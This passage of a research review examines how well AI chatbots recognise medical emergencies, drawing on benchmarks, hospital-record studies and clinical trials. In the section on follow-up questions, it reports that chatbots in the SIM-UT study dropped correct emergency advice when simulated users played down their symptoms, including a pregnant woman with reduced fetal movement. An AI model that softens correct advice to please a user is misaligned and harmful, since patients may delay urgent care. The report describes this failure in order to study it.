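At 74 stages in the main test, the right step was to ask a question. The 11 models did so in only 19.0% of their replies. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action, the share rose to 33.5%, but the most common error, recommending a non-urgent appointment too early, also rose from about 35% of the replies to 42%.

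Some of these replies may also have contained a question, but each reply could have only one label. The two people who checked a sample of the labels found that replies mixing questions with advice were among the hardest to classify.

Mixed replies can also confuse the reader. When someone wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5's reply began with advice to sit down and sip water. It then listed more than a dozen symptoms that would justify an emergency call, then some common causes. Its questions for the user came last. Everything in the reply was reasonable, but a dizzy person could easily stop reading before the questions.

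The order matters because a patient may stop describing her symptoms once she gets advice. If she reads that she should book an appointment, she may close the app before mentioning that one arm feels weak.

### Asking and deciding are separate skills

*ELICITED*, by Zhu and colleagues, tests the two skills in separate experiments. It divides each patient's emergency department record into three parts. The model playing the clinician starts with what a nurse can see on arrival, such as the patient's age and vital signs. The model playing the patient gets the main complaint, the pain score, regular medicines and past illnesses. Neither model receives the third part, which covers what happened after triage.

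In the asking experiment, 11 models questioned the same simulated patient for up to ten rounds. Zhu and colleagues counted the share of the patient's facts that each model obtained. In the deciding experiment, every model read the same finished conversation and chose an ESI level, so a model that asked poor questions was at no disadvantage. The scores come from 1,013 of the 4,041 records.

| | Patient's facts obtained | Weighted kappa for ESI level | Under-triaged |
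|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.05 | 62.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.7% | 0.12 | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.40 | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.52 | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 58.1% | 0.41 | 46.0% |

GLM-4.7-Flash obtained the most facts but also under-triaged the most patients, and its agreement with the recorded levels (kappa) was barely better than chance. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tied for the fewest facts but had the best kappa of the downloadable models. Across all 11 models, the correlation between facts obtained and kappa is about −0.3, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

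After six rounds of questions, all the models had obtained between 52.7% and 53.9% of the facts. They differed more in later rounds, once they had asked the obvious questions. The models that obtained the most facts tended to combine specific questions about symptoms with open-ended ones.

A model can obtain more facts without asking better triage questions. The average record has about seven facts about regular medicines and only one or two about the main complaint, so a model can score well by asking about medicines. The simulated patient can also answer only from the record. If the record lists a headache but not how it began, a model gets no credit for asking about the onset, even though that is the most important question.

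The answers helped on the whole. After each round, Zhu and colleagues gave the facts gathered so far to a simple statistical program, and its predictions of the ESI level improved as more answers came in. After ten rounds the program was right 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level.

The under-triage rates may be high partly because nearly half of the patients had a recorded level of 1 or 2, a much sicker group than usual. The nurses who set those levels could also see the patients, while the models had only the conversation.

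### Does a model know when it is wrong?

If a model were less confident when it made a dangerous mistake, software could send its uncertain answers to a nurse. ChatGPT Health's confidence scores did not help identify its mistakes. Zhu and colleagues looked for a warning signal in other models by asking each to divide its confidence among the five ESI levels. They then examined the errors they class as catastrophic, in which a model assigns level 4 or 5 to a level 1 or 2 patient.

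Most of the models that badly under-triaged patients often enough for analysis were about as confident in those errors as in their correct answers, or more so. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were the exceptions, with lower average confidence in those errors. MedGemma never assigned level 4 or 5, so it couldn't make this kind of error.

A lower average is promising, but it isn't yet a usable way to flag errors. A hospital would have to choose a cut-off below which a nurse reviews the answer, then count how many errors it catches and how many correct answers it sends for review. If the scores for wrong and correct answers overlap a lot, the nurse will end up checking almost everything.

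The models' scores for the individual levels may be more useful than their overall confidence. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to level 4, 15% to level 3 and 15% to level 2. If missing a high-risk patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the referral threshold is 9.1%, so the 15% chance of level 2 is enough to justify referral, even though the model seems fairly confident that the patient can wait. This works only if the percentages are well calibrated.

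### Do follow-up questions make chatbots safer?

Medical Economics reports that an OpenAI spokesperson defended ChatGPT Health partly by saying it was built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions and add context, instead of for giving a single recommendation from a single message. This defence is reasonable in principle, and many of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

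However, the Oxford participants could have conversations of any length, and they chose the right disposition no more often than people without a chatbot. Newer models may do better, since Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5 models as more likely to ask follow-up questions. But *CARE-Bench* included GPT-5.5 and other models from 2026, and on average they still gave advice in most cases where they should have asked a question.

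A longer conversation also gives the patient more chances to talk the chatbot out of good advice. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health services: one for hearing problems in South Africa, one for diabetes and pregnancy in Kenya, and one for lung patients in India. The services ran on versions of ChatGPT, Claude or MedGemma. Another language model simulated the users, who often downplayed their symptoms after the chatbot told them to get help.

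The chatbots recognised the emergencies at first but often backed down when users played down the symptoms. One user was 32 weeks pregnant and had noticed her baby moving less. When she replied that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot told her this "can be normal". Another chatbot agreed that a child who might have meningitis was probably getting over an ear infection. The Kenyan service's chatbot initially stuck to its advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios.

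Mittal and colleagues count such replies as adding no new clinical information. That is debatable, since a few movements or a child being less bothered by light could be a real change. But neither rules out the danger, and a midwife or doctor would still want to see the patient.

After the team revised the instructions and the surrounding software, the Kenyan chatbot did not soften its advice in any such scenario. In one, it kept telling a woman who was 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding to go to hospital, although she gave six different excuses for not going. These results may be too favorable, because the team fixed the service using failures from the same kind of test, and UserTrace, the company behind the testing method, led the study. A chatbot that never softened its advice would also pass, even if the patient gave a good reason to change it.

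Some of the failures came from the software around the language model, so better medical knowledge would not have fixed them. In one conversation, the chatbot warned a new mother about her blood pressure, and then the software closed the session because she had sent a polite reply. In another, a user wrote that she was hearing voices telling her to harm her baby, and the software sent her message to the main menu.

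Other evidence is more encouraging. Cheng (2026), in *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises a study in which a dedicated symptom-assessment platform made patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of care. The study doesn't show that a general chatbot would have the same effect. In a small clinic study, Google's chatbot took histories from 98 real patients and the supervising physicians never had to stop it on safety grounds, but there was no comparison group (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026).

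Follow-up questions can make a chatbot safer, but only if it asks the right ones before giving advice and responds sensibly to the answers. A company that relies on follow-up questions for safety should test whole conversations and publish how many emergencies its chatbot has missed by the end.

### The trouble with simulated patients

Testing whole conversations with real people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tested how well this works by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. It read the same scenarios, chatted with the same three models and answered the same questions, over 300 conversations in total.

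| | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right disposition | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated users did better than the real users and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or all ten chose the wrong one.

Simulated users' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real users find difficult. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, real users scored only about 10 points higher at choosing a disposition in scenarios where simulated users scored 30 points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated.

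The likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole case written out clearly and answers whatever the chatbot asks. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) criticises earlier simulations for reducing patients to generic question-answerers with no individual way of speaking. A real patient may be vague, forget when the pain began, digress about a cough she had last month or not understand the question.

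Researchers can make simulated patients more difficult. Zhu and colleagues vary how talkative the patients are and how well they remember things. Mittal and colleagues warn that simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default, and had local staff compare theirs with real conversations from each service. But someone has to think of each difficulty in advance, and a patient scripted to resist advice six times in a row may be as unrealistic as one who never resists. Privacy rules also often make real conversations unavailable for checking simulated patients, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares its virtual patients with human actors.

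Simulated patients are better for finding failures than for estimating how often failures happen. They can test a chatbot on hundreds of emergencies in a few hours without putting anyone at risk, and the session that closed on a polite reply was a real fault whether a person or a simulated patient typed the reply. To estimate how many people would get the right care, Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots with a varied group of human users before any public release, starting with written scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions once the chatbots do well on those.

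## How do models perform on real hospital records and in clinics?

Hospital records describe real patients, including people with vague complaints and several illnesses. A large hospital also has enough records for researchers to study emergencies that a small clinic might see once a year. But by the time a model reads a record, doctors have already treated the patient, so its advice can't help or harm them. To find out whether a model helps patients, researchers have to use it during care.

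| Design | What it can show about missed emergencies | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads old hospital records | How often it rates patients as less urgent than staff did | Whether its advice would have changed what happened to them |
| Patients use a model while a doctor watches | What kinds of dangerous reply real patients get | How often the model misses emergencies, unless thousands take part |
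| Researchers randomly decide who uses a model | Whether patients come to less harm | A difference in rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

### Ranking patients in pairs

Early work on records tested models on an easier task than triage. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (2024), Williams and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of patients whose ESI levels differed, drawn from the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, and asked which patient was more urgent. GPT-4 chose correctly in 8,940 of 10,000 pairs, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024). On a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time and a resident physician 86%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models may be effective in assessing clinical acuity* (2024).

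All ten combinations of levels were equally common, so the test included many easy pairs, such as a level 1 and a level 5 patient. Ranking also doesn't test whether a model's referral threshold is sensible. In another 2024 study, *Evaluating Large Language Model-Assisted Emergency Triage*, Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues had GPT-4 assign ESI levels to 100 consecutive emergency patients. Its median level was 2, while the nurses and doctors who saw the same data had a median of 3.

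### Two tools and 10,030 emergency records

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers developed SAFE-Triage, a set of tests for tools that patients would use before coming to hospital, and tried it on two tools using records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The first tool is GPT-5.2 with structured instructions. The second is rule-based and uses a statistical formula to set the ESI level from the patient's age, sex, main complaint, history of diabetes or high blood pressure, and a list of yes-or-no symptoms. A language model writes only the accompanying text.

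The team compared each tool's level with the one the triage nurse had recorded.

| | GPT-5.2 | Rule-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Same level or one level more urgent | 86.1% | 67.2% |
| Less urgent than the nurse | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| More urgent than the nurse | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients rated too low | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Level 1 patients rated too low by two or more levels | 1.9% | 45.1% |
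| Patients with acute neurological complaints rated too low | 26.3% | 58.3% |

GPT-5.2 had an overall under-triage rate of 13.1%, but it rated two-thirds of the sickest patients (level 1) too low, almost always by one level. At a triage desk, that mistake could delay treatment that a patient needs immediately. It would matter less for a patient at home, because levels 1 and 2 both call for emergency care, though a level 1 patient should go by ambulance. Nurses also find levels 1 and 2 hard to tell apart. At Kaiser Permanente, they assigned level 2 to almost half of the patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour.

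The nurses in Boston could see the patients and had their vital signs, but the tools had neither advantage. A man with an infection might report only fever and weakness, while the nurse notices that his skin is grey and his blood pressure is falling. Some of the 67.1% therefore reflects missing measurements rather than poor judgement. The team also left out patients who seemed to have bypassed triage, for example because they needed CPR, which removed some of the most obvious emergencies. The comparison with nurses is unfair to the tools, but the test does resemble use at home, where most people couldn't give a chatbot their blood pressure.

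GPT-5.2 under-triaged patients with neurological complaints at twice its overall rate, which is worrying because these complaints can include strokes, which need urgent treatment. This rate comes from 551 patients in an exploratory analysis, and the nurse's triage level may have been wrong for some of them. For injury-related complaints, GPT-5.2 under-triaged 14.2% of patients, close to its overall rate.

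The rule-based tool's results probably overstate its performance, even though they are worse, because the team fitted its formula to the same 10,030 records. When they held back a fifth of the records for testing, its accuracy was 39.6%. The formula also treats any symptom the record doesn't mention as absent, as Auger and Scott suspected language models of doing with incomplete headache histories.

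Every patient in the test was ill enough to be admitted to hospital, and only 43 of the 10,030 had a level of 4 or 5. The results therefore can't show whether either tool would recognise someone who could safely stay at home.

### More accurate but less consistent

Heerschap and colleagues also ran both tools 20 times on each of 40 cases prepared from the records. The rule-based tool gave a case the same ESI level every time, as expected of a formula, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common level in 85% of runs on average. GPT-5.2's advice to the patient, which ranged from calling an ambulance to self-care, was more consistent. It matched the most common answer in 95% of runs, compared with 96% for the rule-based tool. A hospital choosing only by the consistency of ESI levels would have picked the rule-based tool, which was less accurate and under-triaged more than twice as many patients as GPT-5.2.

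Two critical care doctors then rated the tools' answers to the 40 cases on a six-point scale and preferred GPT-5.2 on all 13 qualities. They gave it 5.98 for clarity, and its three lowest marks were for asking enough questions (5.18), diagnosis (5.29) and its triage recommendation (5.35). These marks are high, but the doctors knew which tool had written each answer. Two emergency physicians who later reviewed the cases were stricter, mainly about caution and whether a user should trust the answer.

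The conversations behind these ratings were also easier than real ones. A language model played the patient, gave short, direct answers and said it was unsure in only 0.8% of its replies to GPT-5.2. The simulated patient could answer the rule-based tool only with yes or no, and it answered "no" about any symptom missing from the record, which may have put the tool at a disadvantage.

### Right urgency, wrong disease

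A tool can also judge urgency correctly without naming the disease. Heerschap and colleagues ran each tool 20 times on 21 patients, each with one of five dangerous conditions. Two of these are uncommon diseases, thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (TTP), which causes small clots throughout the body, and myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles, sometimes including those used for breathing.

| Condition | Patients | Usual level matched the nurse's: GPT-5.2 | Rule-based tool | Disease named as main diagnosis: GPT-5.2 | Rule-based tool |
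|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 of 100 runs | 0 of 100 |
| Worsening myasthenia gravis | 4 | 4 | 4 | 45 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Stroke | 4 | 3 | 4 | 63 of 80 | 47 of 80 |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 44 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Heart attack | 4 | 2 | 3 | 58 of 80 | 40 of 80 |

The rule-based tool never named myasthenia gravis, yet its usual urgency level was right for all four patients who had it. Across the five conditions, GPT-5.2 named the disease twice as often as the rule-based tool, but it matched the nurse's urgency level for 13 patients, while the rule-based tool matched it for 15. That difference is far too small to show that the rule-based tool judges urgency better, but the results do show that naming the disease more often didn't automatically lead to better triage.

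Failing to name TTP is also forgivable, because the diagnosis usually depends on blood tests. It is more worrying that the triage level GPT-5.2 usually assigned was too low for three of the 12 patients with a stroke, a clot in the lung or a heart attack, including one for whom it was two levels too low. With so few patients, the true rate of such errors could be much lower or higher.

### Do vital signs solve the problem?

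Models can still perform poorly when the record includes vital signs. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The patients covered the full range of urgency, from people who went home to people who needed resuscitation. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs the triage physician recorded.

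The best two of the seven models, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5, had a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.47 against the physicians' ESI levels. The worst, the fast version of GPT-5, reached 0.18. A kappa of 0.47 is only moderate agreement, even though the measure penalises one-level errors lightly. On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

The models also had to choose where in the hospital each patient should go. Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate at this, had an F1 score of 0.87 for ophthalmology but only 0.19 for the shock room, where staff treat patients in immediate danger. Recognising an eye problem takes little more than reading the complaint, while choosing the shock room requires judging how ill the patient is.

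But the list of destinations mixed departments with levels of urgency, so a patient with a life-threatening heart problem could reasonably go to either cardiology or the shock room. Claude's score for orthopaedics was even lower, at 0.02, which suggests that it sometimes categorised patients differently from how the hospital usually did.

Whether the models erred toward too much or too little care also depended on the question. When Nedos and colleagues asked whether each patient needed admission, the fast version of GPT-5 identified fewer than 25% of those the physicians had admitted. Alibaba's Qwen identified about 79%, but it also recommended admitting about 43% of the patients the physicians had sent home. GPT-5 tended to rate patients as too urgent, yet it also tended to recommend sending home people who needed admission. A hospital can't assume that a model that is cautious about one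 decision will be cautious about another.

### A finished record is easier than a conversation

A record also presents all the facts at once, after someone has decided what to write down. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested models on facts that arrive one exchange at a time. They gave six models conversations between a nurse and a patient, stopping at five points to ask for an ESI level.

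All six models agreed with the reference levels less well at every stopping point than on completed records. The best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.295, while three clinicians who read the same conversations scored between 0.887 and 0.929. The clinicians' scores suggest that the conversations contained enough evidence to assign the levels accurately. The paper's title indicates that the models tended to stick with the patient's first complaint instead of revising their assessments as she said more.

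A language model wrote 425 of these conversations and clinicians wrote the other 50, so none came from a real triage desk. The gap is still a reason to be careful with results from hospital records.

### Second opinions on real emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) also used records from real emergency patients in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*. They gave 76 cases from Beth Israel Deaconess to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and to two experienced physicians. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of each case, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them.

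| Share of lists with the right diagnosis or one very close to it | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. This is an impressive result in a test of diagnosis from sparse notes.

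But o1 didn't have to judge how urgent the patients were. According to *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the triage information it received already included the nurse's urgency rating, along with the vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis. All the patients were also ill enough for the hospital to admit, so the test couldn't show whether the model would send home someone who needed to stay.

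Another experiment in the paper tested more directly whether dangerous conditions would be missed, using teaching cases that each had a list of "cannot-miss" diagnoses. In the typical case, an early version of o1 included 92% of them at the triage stage. That was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians, although the model had clearly done better than both at explaining its reasoning. With only 18 cases, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often centre on triage, disposition and immediate treatment rather than on diagnostic accuracy.

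### No safety stops among 98 patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, published in *The Lancet* in October 2026, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested Google's AMIE chatbot with patients of a primary care clinic at the same hospital. AMIE asks about a patient's symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The 98 patients in the analysis each chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment and then saw their clinician as planned.

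A physician watched every chat live and had to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the chatbot or asked to end the chat, or if the conversation could lead to clinical harm. No physician had to stop a chat. AMIE's first suggested diagnosis was right for 56% of patients, and the right diagnosis was among its first three for 75%.

The absence of safety stops is very weak evidence about missed emergencies, mainly because patients could take part only if clinic staff had decided that they didn't need emergency care. The researchers also excluded people with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint, and anyone who could only use a phone.

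If this screening was good but imperfect, and one in 500 of the remaining patients had an emergency, a group of 98 would have an 82% chance of containing none. A chatbot that missed every emergency would therefore usually complete such a study without a mistake. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit for the rate of safety stops of about 3% of all conversations. It doesn't limit the share of emergencies the chatbot would miss, which could be anything from zero to 100%, because the study may not have included any emergencies.

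At a rate of one emergency per 500 patients, the clinic would need to see about 150,000 patients to observe 300 emergencies, but it had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study period.

The supervising physicians also intervened in ways that did not count as safety stops. In one case, a physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. At home, nobody would have asked the question or added the warning. Live Well News reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats.

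One doctor later rated a conversation as "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The researchers say the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management", but their study shows that patients can give a history to a chatbot under close supervision. In 33 of the 44 questionnaires, doctors said the transcript helped them prepare.

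### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

The strongest evidence on patients' health comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, health workers with three years of training and an internship, use a program called AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background while they fill in a patient's record. A green mark means the model flagged no problems, a yellow one comes with advice, and the officer must read a red one before continuing. If vital signs are missing from the record, the mark is red.

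*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits in which clinicians had an AI decision-support program with visits in which they did not, 39,849 in total. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the program. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI or the local county.

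In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. An expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
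| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI Consult group had slightly more failures before adjustment. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where a larger share of patients were in the AI Consult group, the raw totals would make the program look worse than it was.

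The trial provides much weaker evidence about missed emergencies. The researchers excluded anyone who needed immediate stabilisation or referral on arrival, so the program could only have caught emergencies that weren't obvious at that point. There were only 31 deaths and hospital admissions, the outcomes most likely to include such cases. The adjusted odds of death or admission could be anywhere from 70% lower to almost twice as high with the program. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference doesn't establish that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

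The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other group. These numbers are small compared with the total number of patients, but not compared with the treatment failures, of which there were about 100 in each group. Some of the patients who couldn't be reached may have been in another hospital, so the study could have missed treatment failures among them.

The program seemed to improve the officers' decisions. Experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when an officer had used it. But officers didn't always act on its warnings. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, they followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 918 of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

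Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care". Settling the question would require a trial of about 139,000 people. The team considered extending its trial but decided against it.

### Trials of triage itself

As of late 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have measured how many emergencies a language model missed when triaging patients in an emergency department or by telephone. Some studies have come close to the real setting. For *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) recorded real triage conversations in Korean emergency departments, but the models analysed them afterwards and did not affect anyone's care.

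There is more experience with AI triage tools in general. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29% in the studies it covers. No study reported a serious adverse event that the researchers attributed to the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the 2% comes from a study that may have counted only under-triage likely to cause harm, and one study with an 11% rate had only 126 assessments. At least one of the tools was in use during the COVID-19 surge, before today's chatbots, so the rates don't apply to current language models.

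In that study, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies had no emergency department visit in the next 48 hours. They may have ignored the advice, gone elsewhere or recovered. A trial that scored only the tool's answers would count all of them as caught emergencies, including any who needed hospital treatment and never got it.

The opposite problem arises when a model tells people to stay at home. If one of them has a stroke and is treated at another hospital, the first hospital's records won't show the mistake. Researchers would have to contact these patients or search the records of every hospital in the area, and do so equally thoroughly for both groups.

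A triage trial could be smaller if it counted missed emergencies instead of deaths. Suppose ordinary care misses 10% of emergencies and a model would cut that to 5%. A trial would need about 430 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That would take about 43,000 people in total if 2% of a chatbot's users had an emergency, or about 8,600 in an emergency department where 10% of arrivals had one. Showing that the model also reduced deaths or disability would take many more people, because many missed emergencies end without lasting harm.

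Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess are planning a waiting-room study of MAI-DxO, and the study will also need follow-up. When the system and a physician disagree about how long a patient can wait, only the patient's later outcome can help show which was right.

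## What happens when an emergency is missed, and what can catch it?

A missed emergency harms the patient mainly through delay. She usually reaches a doctor eventually, but depending on her condition, the delay can result in anything from a more painful night to death.

### What delay does to the patient

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and the tissue beyond it starts to die. Several treatments help, but each has a time limit. *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke*, a study of 408 patients at one Japanese hospital, counted how many missed a treatment because doctors diagnosed the stroke late.

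| Treatment | Time limit after onset | Patients who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug that dissolves the clot | 4.5 hours | 7 |
| Removing the clot through a catheter | 6 hours, or 24 for some patients | 0 |
| Two drugs that stop new clots | 24 hours | 7 |
| Aspirin | 48 hours | 13 |

Doctors diagnosed 49 of the 408 patients late, and 18 of those 49 missed at least one treatment. Someone at home who followed advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would miss the clot-dissolving drug and could miss every other treatment in the table.

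A transient ischaemic attack (TIA) starts like a stroke, but the symptoms soon disappear. According to *Patient delay in TIA* (Dolmans, Hoes and colleagues, 2018), the risk of a full stroke is then high, especially in the first 48 hours, and urgent preventive treatment lowers it substantially. The patient may therefore feel perfectly well when she most urgently needs care.

An aortic dissection can kill even faster. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 0.5% to 2% of patients die for each hour after symptoms begin, if the tear is in the part of the aorta nearest the heart. If that rate stayed constant, 11% to 38% would die within a day. The paper also cites studies in which heart attack patients were more likely to die or have another heart attack the longer a hospital took to reopen the blocked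 artery.

Testicular torsion rarely kills, but surgeons generally have only about six hours before the chance of saving the testicle drops sharply. Diabetic ketoacidosis and sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, have no such cut-off, but both can get worse by the hour. Late treatment still helps, but by then the patient may need intensive care.

### Under-triage inside a hospital

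The 2025 study by Sax and colleagues also measured how long under-triaged patients wait once they reach the hospital. It covers 5,929 patients at the Kaiser Permanente emergency departments who were diagnosed with subarachnoid haemorrhage, aortic dissection or the type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them, by the same rules as in the team's earlier work.

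These are the typical times from arrival, adjusted for differences such as age, vital signs and main complaint:

| | Correctly triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed: head scan ordered | 12.8 minutes | 15.2 minutes |
| Brain bleed: blood pressure drug ordered | 85.0 minutes | 118.3 minutes |
| Brain bleed: left the emergency department | 142.6 minutes | 150.3 minutes |
| Dissection: chest scan ordered | 37.2 minutes | 46.1 minutes |
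| Dissection: beta-blocker ordered | 30.7 minutes | 48.3 minutes |
| Dissection: left the emergency department | 295 minutes | 359 minutes |

The delays may not matter much for a brain bleed, because two extra minutes before a scan order is probably trivial and doctors aren't sure how much lowering the blood pressure helps. The extra 64 minutes for a dissection is more worrying. If it delayed surgery by the same amount, the hourly estimates above would imply about one extra death for every 50 to 200 under-triaged patients. This is only a rough calculation, because Sax and colleagues didn't measure deaths.

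All these patients were already in a hospital, where most delays lasted minutes. A chatbot user who waits until the next day delays care by about 24 hours.

### Why under-triaged patients are hard to compare

Comparing death rates can give a misleading measure of the harm of under-triage. Suppose 100 people arrive unconscious with a brain bleed, go straight to level 1, and 40 die. Another 100 walk in with a stiff neck, wait at level 3, and six die, two of them because of the wait. The under-triaged group has a much lower death rate, even though under-triage killed two people.

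The bias can also run the other way, because nurses tend to under-triage patients with unusual symptoms, and doctors may find those patients hard to diagnose too. In the 2025 study, headache was one of the first two complaints for only 45.8% of the patients with a brain bleed. Statistical adjustment helps, but it can't account for what the nurse saw but didn't record.

The definition of under-triage can also distort comparisons. A heart attack patient who reached the catheter laboratory within an hour counted as under-triaged unless she had been assigned to level 1, so fast treatment could itself cause a patient to be classified as under-triaged. Sax and colleagues therefore did not compare lengths of stay for heart attacks.

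The study also includes only patients whose emergency doctors made the right diagnosis. It would leave out a woman who was diagnosed with migraine, went home, and died of a brain bleed two days later, even though triage mistakes matter most for patients like her.

Van Wegen and colleagues compared three triage systems. In-hospital mortality among patients in the least urgent category was 12.4% under the Netherlands Triage Standard, 6.3% under the Manchester system and 0.8% under the ESI, according to figures quoted in *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025). Van Wegen and colleagues suggest that the ESI may carry less risk of under-triage. However, the study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the gap, and some of the deaths may have had nothing to do with waiting.

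### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

No study has counted how many people chatbots harm by missing emergencies. A rough estimate would multiply five numbers:

people harmed = users × share with an emergency × miss rate × share who follow the advice × share harmed by the delay

Every figure in this example is an assumption:

| Step | Assumed share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a chatbot about new symptoms | – | 1,000,000 |
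| Have an emergency | 2% | 20,000 |
| Get advice that misses it | 10% | 2,000 |
| Follow the advice and wait | 50% | 1,000 |
| Suffer lasting harm from the delay | 20% | 200 |

The result is extremely uncertain because errors in the four percentages multiply. If the true value of each could be anywhere from half to twice the figure used, the result could be anywhere from about 13 to 3,200.

The last percentage is particularly hard to estimate. In the Japanese study, 37% of the patients with a late diagnosis missed out on a treatment, but starting aspirin late doesn't always cause lasting harm, and in many other emergencies a delay is less harmful than in a stroke. The number of users is also easy to overstate, because the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day include many who want a recipe or an explanation of a bill.

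### What would they have done without a chatbot?

Some of the 1,000 people who waited would have waited anyway, and a chatbot can also persuade people to go who would otherwise have stayed at home. To include both effects, suppose that 80% of the people it correctly tells to go do so. With a miss rate of 10%, 3,600 people ignore good advice and 1,000 follow bad advice, so 4,600 of the 20,000 wait.

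That could be better or worse than having no chatbot, depending on how many people would have waited without one. The table is again based on the assumption that waiting harms one in five people.

| Would have waited without a chatbot | Chatbot misses 10% | Chatbot misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 320 more people harmed | 800 more |
| 30% | 280 fewer | 200 more |
| 50% | 1,080 fewer | 600 fewer |

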